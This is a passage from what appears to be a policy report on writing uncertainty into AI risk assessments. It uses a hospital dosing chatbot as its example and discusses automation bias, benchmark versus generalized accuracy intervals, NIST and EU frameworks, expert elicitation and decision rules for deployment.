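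Knowing that AI makes mistakes is, on its own, weak protection against relying on its wrong answers. Many of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants said they knew this, but some still accepted the AI's answers without checking. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when a wrong answer opened with first-person doubt, which is about as specific a warning as an overseer could hope for, people answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI.

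*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. A provider can put a warning about automation bias in the manual, but the hospital decides how many patients nurses have and whether they have time to open the drug reference.

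A hospital that wants to count its nurses as a safeguard needs evidence that they catch wrong doses the chatbot presents confidently. The most direct evidence would come from a test with simulated patients, in which the hospital mixes known errors with right answers without telling the nurses which are which. The errors should be ones the chatbot has made with high confidence, since an invented tenfold overdose is easier to spot. The hospital should also count how many right doses the nurses reject, because a nurse who rejected everything would catch every error. A comparison group should work through the same cases without the chatbot.

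The hospital would need nurses to catch 29 out of 29 such errors to show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90%. At a realistic error rate of 2%, the test would need about 1,450 doses to include that many errors. Adding more errors would shorten the test but would also make the nurses more alert. The experiments by Kim, Villavicencio and Bo and their colleagues all have this weakness, since about half of the advice on their yes/no and multiple-choice questions was wrong. The hospital should repeat the test after some months of use, when the chatbot is no longer new.

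The result could change the hospital's estimate of harm. Suppose the chatbot gives 200 wrong doses in 10,000, and its confidence score sends 120 of them to a pharmacist. The other 80 go to nurses with no warning. If the nurses catch 90% of these, 8 reach patients. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants in the first-person group overcame only 44% of the wrong answers that carried no hedge. If the nurses catch wrong doses at that rate, 45 reach patients.

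## Ways to write uncertainty into a risk assessment

An organisation can include uncertainty in the figures a risk assessment records and in the rules it uses to make decisions. Intervals on test results and a note on the strength of the evidence take little work, and the main frameworks already allow them. Quantitative risk models and continual monitoring take much more work, and there is little evidence yet that their estimates are accurate enough to decide whether to use a system. Recording uncertainty protects patients only if the width of a range can change the decision.

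### Which interval to report

An interval around a test score can describe a model's accuracy on the questions in the test or on the wider set of questions they represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Suppose the hospital asks its children's chatbot the same 50 questions ten times each, and the chatbot always gets the same one wrong. The hospital then knows that the benchmark accuracy is almost exactly 98%, but it knows much less about the generalized accuracy, because the error rate on other children's doses could be anywhere from 0.05% to 10.6%.

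Let $p$ be a model's chance of answering a given question correctly, which varies from question to question. If a test asks $n$ questions $k$ times each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nk}}_{\text{benchmark accuracy}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nk}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{n}}_{\text{generalized accuracy}}.$$

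The shared term comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs, so repeating the questions reduces it. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes an extra term. That term comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions reduces it.

NIST's summary of the report gives an example in which a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of puzzles. On word problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On problems about whether an argument is logically valid, the pattern was the reverse. Extreme versions of the two patterns, with 100 questions each, show why this matters for generalized accuracy:

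| Model | Standard error, each question asked once | Standard error, each question asked ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on 83% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 83% likely to be right on every question | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could pay for a lead that would disappear on other questions of the same kind. Keller and colleagues also recommend a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but needs more assumptions about the data.

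Small tests can leave very wide intervals. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compared models with people on 37 reasoning questions and put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. The 95% interval was 86 to 100, allowing for the choice of questions, the choice of people and variation between runs. The best estimate for another model was the 53rd percentile, with an interval from 0 to 91.

Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for some purposes, such as comparing two models on the same problems, but a hospital nearly always needs generalized accuracy. Even the interval for generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test.

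### Testing more than accuracy

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to a draft NIST guide on automated tests of language models. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make reliability an evaluation objective alongside capability, and they divide it into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
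- **Robustness:** whether it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults.
- **Predictability:** whether its confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how much harm its failures do.

One study tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally.

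Knowing whether the chatbot makes the same errors each time would help the hospital choose a safeguard. If the errors always concern the same few drugs, the hospital can remove those drugs from its list. If they concern different drugs from run to run, the hospital can't do this, but a confidence score based on repeated answers has a better chance of catching them. Five runs are too few to rule out occasional errors, though.

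NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) takes a broader approach to testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). An organisation sets its objectives, decides what to measure, carries out the tests and interprets the results. If the hospital's objective is that children do not receive wrong doses, it must measure how often nurses catch the chatbot's errors as well as the chatbot's error rate, which is all an accuracy benchmark would cover.

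The draft contains no standard list of tests. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, welcomes this because organisations can become good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. Marks suggests managers ask, among other things, what the organisation did not test. However, a hospital could choose only tests its chatbot is likely to pass, and an auditor would have no standard set to compare them with. NIST took comments on the draft until October 6, 2026.

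### A register entry before and after

A probability box gives a lower and an upper limit, instead of a single probability, for the chance of seeing no more than a given number of errors. Suppose again that the hospital's pharmacists can correct 30 wrong doses in every 1,000. For the adult chatbot, whose error rate is between 1.7% and 2.3%, the chance that 30 corrections will be enough is between about 94% and 99.9%. For the children's chatbot, that chance is between almost 0% and almost 100%.

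The gap between the limits represents epistemic uncertainty and would shrink with more checks. The variation that remains at any one error rate is aleatoric. An analyst can draw the box without assuming that some error rates are more plausible than others, but the box then does not distinguish 10.6% from 2%, although the test results fit 2% much better. The true error rate can also fall outside limits taken from a 95% interval, and a box as wide as the one for the children's chatbot shows only that the hospital needs more data.

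A separate rating can describe how strong the knowledge behind a range is. Touzet and colleagues cite a scale by Paté-Cornell that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. An analysis at Level 1 identifies the worst case, and one at Level 5 presents a family of risk curves, which show the probability of each level of harm and the confidence in those probabilities. This scale rates the analysis more than the evidence. A simpler rating based on facts that anyone can check would be more practical for a risk register, which is an organisation's list of its risks.

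Here is how the hospital could rewrite its entry for the children's chatbot:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A child receives a wrong dose | A child receives a wrong dose |
| Chatbot's error rate | 2% | 0.05% to 10.6% (1 error in 50 doses) |
| Share of errors that nurses catch | – | Not tested, so 0% to 100% |
| Wrong doses given, per 10,000 | – | 0 to 1,060 |
| Severity | Possible death | Possible death |
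| Strength of evidence | – | Weak: 50 doses, none for newborns |
| Rating | Amber | Not settled: the 5% limit is inside the range |
| Action | Review in a year | Pharmacist checks every dose; no use for newborns; test more doses and test the nurses |

The new entry helps the hospital decide what to test. If nurses caught all 29 planted errors in a test, the hospital could be 95% confident that nurses miss fewer than 10% of errors, which would lower the ceiling from 1,060 wrong doses to 106. If pharmacists instead checked 1,000 more doses and found 20 more errors, the top of the error range would fall to about 3%, and the ceiling to about 300. Both tests together would lower it to about 30. The nurse test lowers the ceiling more but could take more work if errors are as rare in the test as in normal use.

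The entry still depends on honest judgement. A manager in a hurry could call 50 doses "moderate" evidence, so the hospital should define the words in advance. For example, it could reserve "strong" for at least 1,000 recent doses, drawn from every group of patients who will use the chatbot, though the choice of number would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Risk models that keep experts' disagreements

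Some risks, such as the number of extra cyberattacks a new model will cause, cannot be measured before release, so there is no test result to put an interval around. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses experts' estimates instead. It models nine kinds of attack, each as the product of the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. Experts estimated how these would change if an AI model could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two.

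The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing values at random many times to see how the result varies. Each time, they picked one expert and drew all the values from that expert's ranges. An example from the hospital shows why this is better than averaging:

| | Errors per month | Share nurses miss | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 10% | 1 |
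| Expert B | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Averaging each column first | 55 | 30% | 16.5 |
| Picking one expert at a time | – | – | 1 or 50, average 25.5 |

Averaging first hides the disagreement and, because B is more pessimistic about both quantities, also makes the expected harm too low.

The human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and each had to provide about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which the model also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's,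 in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The simulated experts also disagreed less, which could make the final range too narrow. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found a similar pattern on a different question. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of estimates from 1,321 AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. A company that replaced its experts with simulated ones would appear less uncertain without having learned anything.

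Ranges from human experts have problems too. An expert should usually give a wider range when their estimate is far from everyone else's, but Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among their nine experts. In an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the final interval was wide largely because two groups of experts disagreed, and some experts had interpreted the question differently. Clearer wording might have narrowed that interval without any new knowledge about AI.

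Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They argue that publishing the numbers is still useful because experts can see which step they disagree about.

A wide range is sometimes enough to act on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts its model of cyber risk from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about \$500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of \$100 billion to \$1 trillion. If a new AI model increased that by 10%, the added harm would be between \$10 billion and \$100 billion a year. A regulator with a limit of \$1 billion a year could reject the model without knowing where in that range the true figure was. However, the 10% would need its own range, and Anterola and colleagues chose most of their model's other inputs themselves, for illustration.

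### Estimates that change with use

An assessment made before release becomes outdated when the developer updates the model or the patients change. Combining new results with old ones can hide a change in the error rate. Suppose an update raises the adult chatbot's error rate from 2% to 6%, and pharmacists then check 500 more doses and find 30 errors. Adding these to the original 200 errors in 10,000 doses gives an overall rate of 2.2%, which looks almost unchanged. The new doses alone give 6%, with a 95% interval of about 4.1% to 8.5%.

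Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that treats risk as constantly changeable. It predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings and measures how far events differ from the prediction. It then estimates whether the data, hardware or model is the likely cause, updates its assessment of each, and can restrict the use of a risky component. The organisation sets a risk budget for each component, and the system is acceptable if the total estimated risk is within the total budget. One component can therefore exceed its budget if the others are far enough below theirs.

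Banerjee and Raju prove that the method stays within its budget and detects problems in time, but only under stated assumptions, and they illustrate it with an example rather than a trial in a working organisation. The software does not observe harm directly, so someone must first specify how bad each outcome is. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible. They say that users could add human oversight and the setting in which people use the system, but the basic version leaves both out, so for the hospital it would omit the nurses.

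A simpler method, which Banerjee and Raju attribute to Zhang and colleagues, combines many automatic judgements of a system's outputs with a small number known to be correct. It calculates a lower bound on the current risk and limits the chance of a false alarm, however often someone looks at the results. The hospital could use it to detect a rise in errors with fewer pharmacist checks. But a low bound does not show that the chatbot is safe, since the true risk could be much higher.

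### Rules for acting on ignorance

**Wider margins.** The hospital can compare its 5% limit with the top of the interval instead of the measured rate. The adult chatbot passes at 2.3% and the children's chatbot fails at 10.6%. This rule is easy to check, but an organisation can cheat by testing until it gets a good result. Suppose a chatbot's true error rate is exactly 5%, and the hospital will accept the chatbot once it is 95% confident that the rate is lower. With one test of a fixed size, the chatbot has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the hospital checks the results after 59, 93 and 124 doses and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to about 9%. The hospital should fix the number of doses in advance or use a method that corrects for repeated checks.

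**A duty to test further.** The hospital must collect more data whenever the limit is inside the interval, because more data could change the decision. This would apply to the children's chatbot but not to the adult one. If 200 more checks brought the children's total to 5 errors in 250 doses, the interval would be 0.7% to 4.6%, and the duty would end. At \$20 each, those checks would cost \$4,000. The hospital might never find enough cases of a rare disease, so the rule also needs a deadline and a default decision.

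**Staged release.** The hospital can start with one ward where a pharmacist checks every dose, and relax the checks as evidence accumulates. This gives it realistic data while limiting the harm. Each stage should end when the hospital has enough evidence, not after a set number of weeks. Staged release works less well when a developer cannot reverse a step. For example, a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied. In Anterola and colleagues' model, the estimated harm is higher with a public interface than with restricted access, and can be higher still if people can download the weights.

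**No deployment without a bound.** The strictest rule is not to use a system if nobody can show that a key quantity is below its limit. Under this rule, the hospital would not use its chatbot for newborns until someone had tested it on them. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence on biological weapons to set a numerical threshold, and listed the missing evidence instead. They did not conclude that developers should stop. A general ban on risks without a demonstrated bound could block useful systems even when nobody has measured the risks of the alternatives either, and could tempt organisations to produce a bound from poor evidence.

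*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) combines intervals with rules of this kind. It gives every score an interval and marks an area with no suitable test "N/A" instead of zero. Some failures override other results. For example, an agent that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of tests gets the lowest safety rating whatever its other safety scores. If an evaluator used only the measured rate, an agent with a true rate of 25% would have about a 23% chance of avoiding this penalty in a test of 20 tasks. Applying the 20% threshold to the top of the interval would largely prevent that. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested their scheme in real deployments.

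### Cost, auditing and adoption

| Change | Cost | What an auditor could check | Likely way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals on test results | Almost nothing once the test is done | The calculation | Choose easy questions |
| Ranges and a rating for evidence | A few lines per risk | Whether the evidence exists | Call weak evidence strong |
| Quantitative risk model | Weeks or months of experts' time | The inputs and assumptions | Choose experts who agree |
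| Continual estimates | Permanent monitoring and marking | The logs and marked samples | Mark only routine cases |
| Decision rules | More tests and possible delay | Whether the organisation followed the rule | Test until the system passes |

Intervals cannot correct for a model's earlier exposure to the test questions. NIST's new evaluation programme keeps its data hidden from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The hospital could likewise keep its marked doses private.

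An organisation could adopt all five changes under the frameworks as they stand. Under NIST's framework, the hospital could report generalized accuracy in MEASURE 2.5 and use the new register entry for MAP 5.1. If it were certified under ISO/IEC 42001, it could write a decision rule into its documented method, and the auditor could check whether it followed the rule. Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a dosing chatbot sets its own test thresholds, so it could require the top of the interval to be below 5%. It could also print the interval in the instructions for use.

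Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must ensure that their evaluations have external validity, meaning that the results hold outside the test (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). An interval for benchmark accuracy alone would not show that.

Making the changes compulsory is harder. Europe's harmonised standards could require intervals and minimum test sizes without an amendment to the Act, and the planned ISO/IEC specification on uncertainty could supply the methods. Decision rules would benefit most from being written into a standard, because an organisation can abandon a rule it wrote for itself when the rule becomes burdensome. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause. A provider that stopped following a harmonised standard would lose the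 presumption that it complies with the Act.
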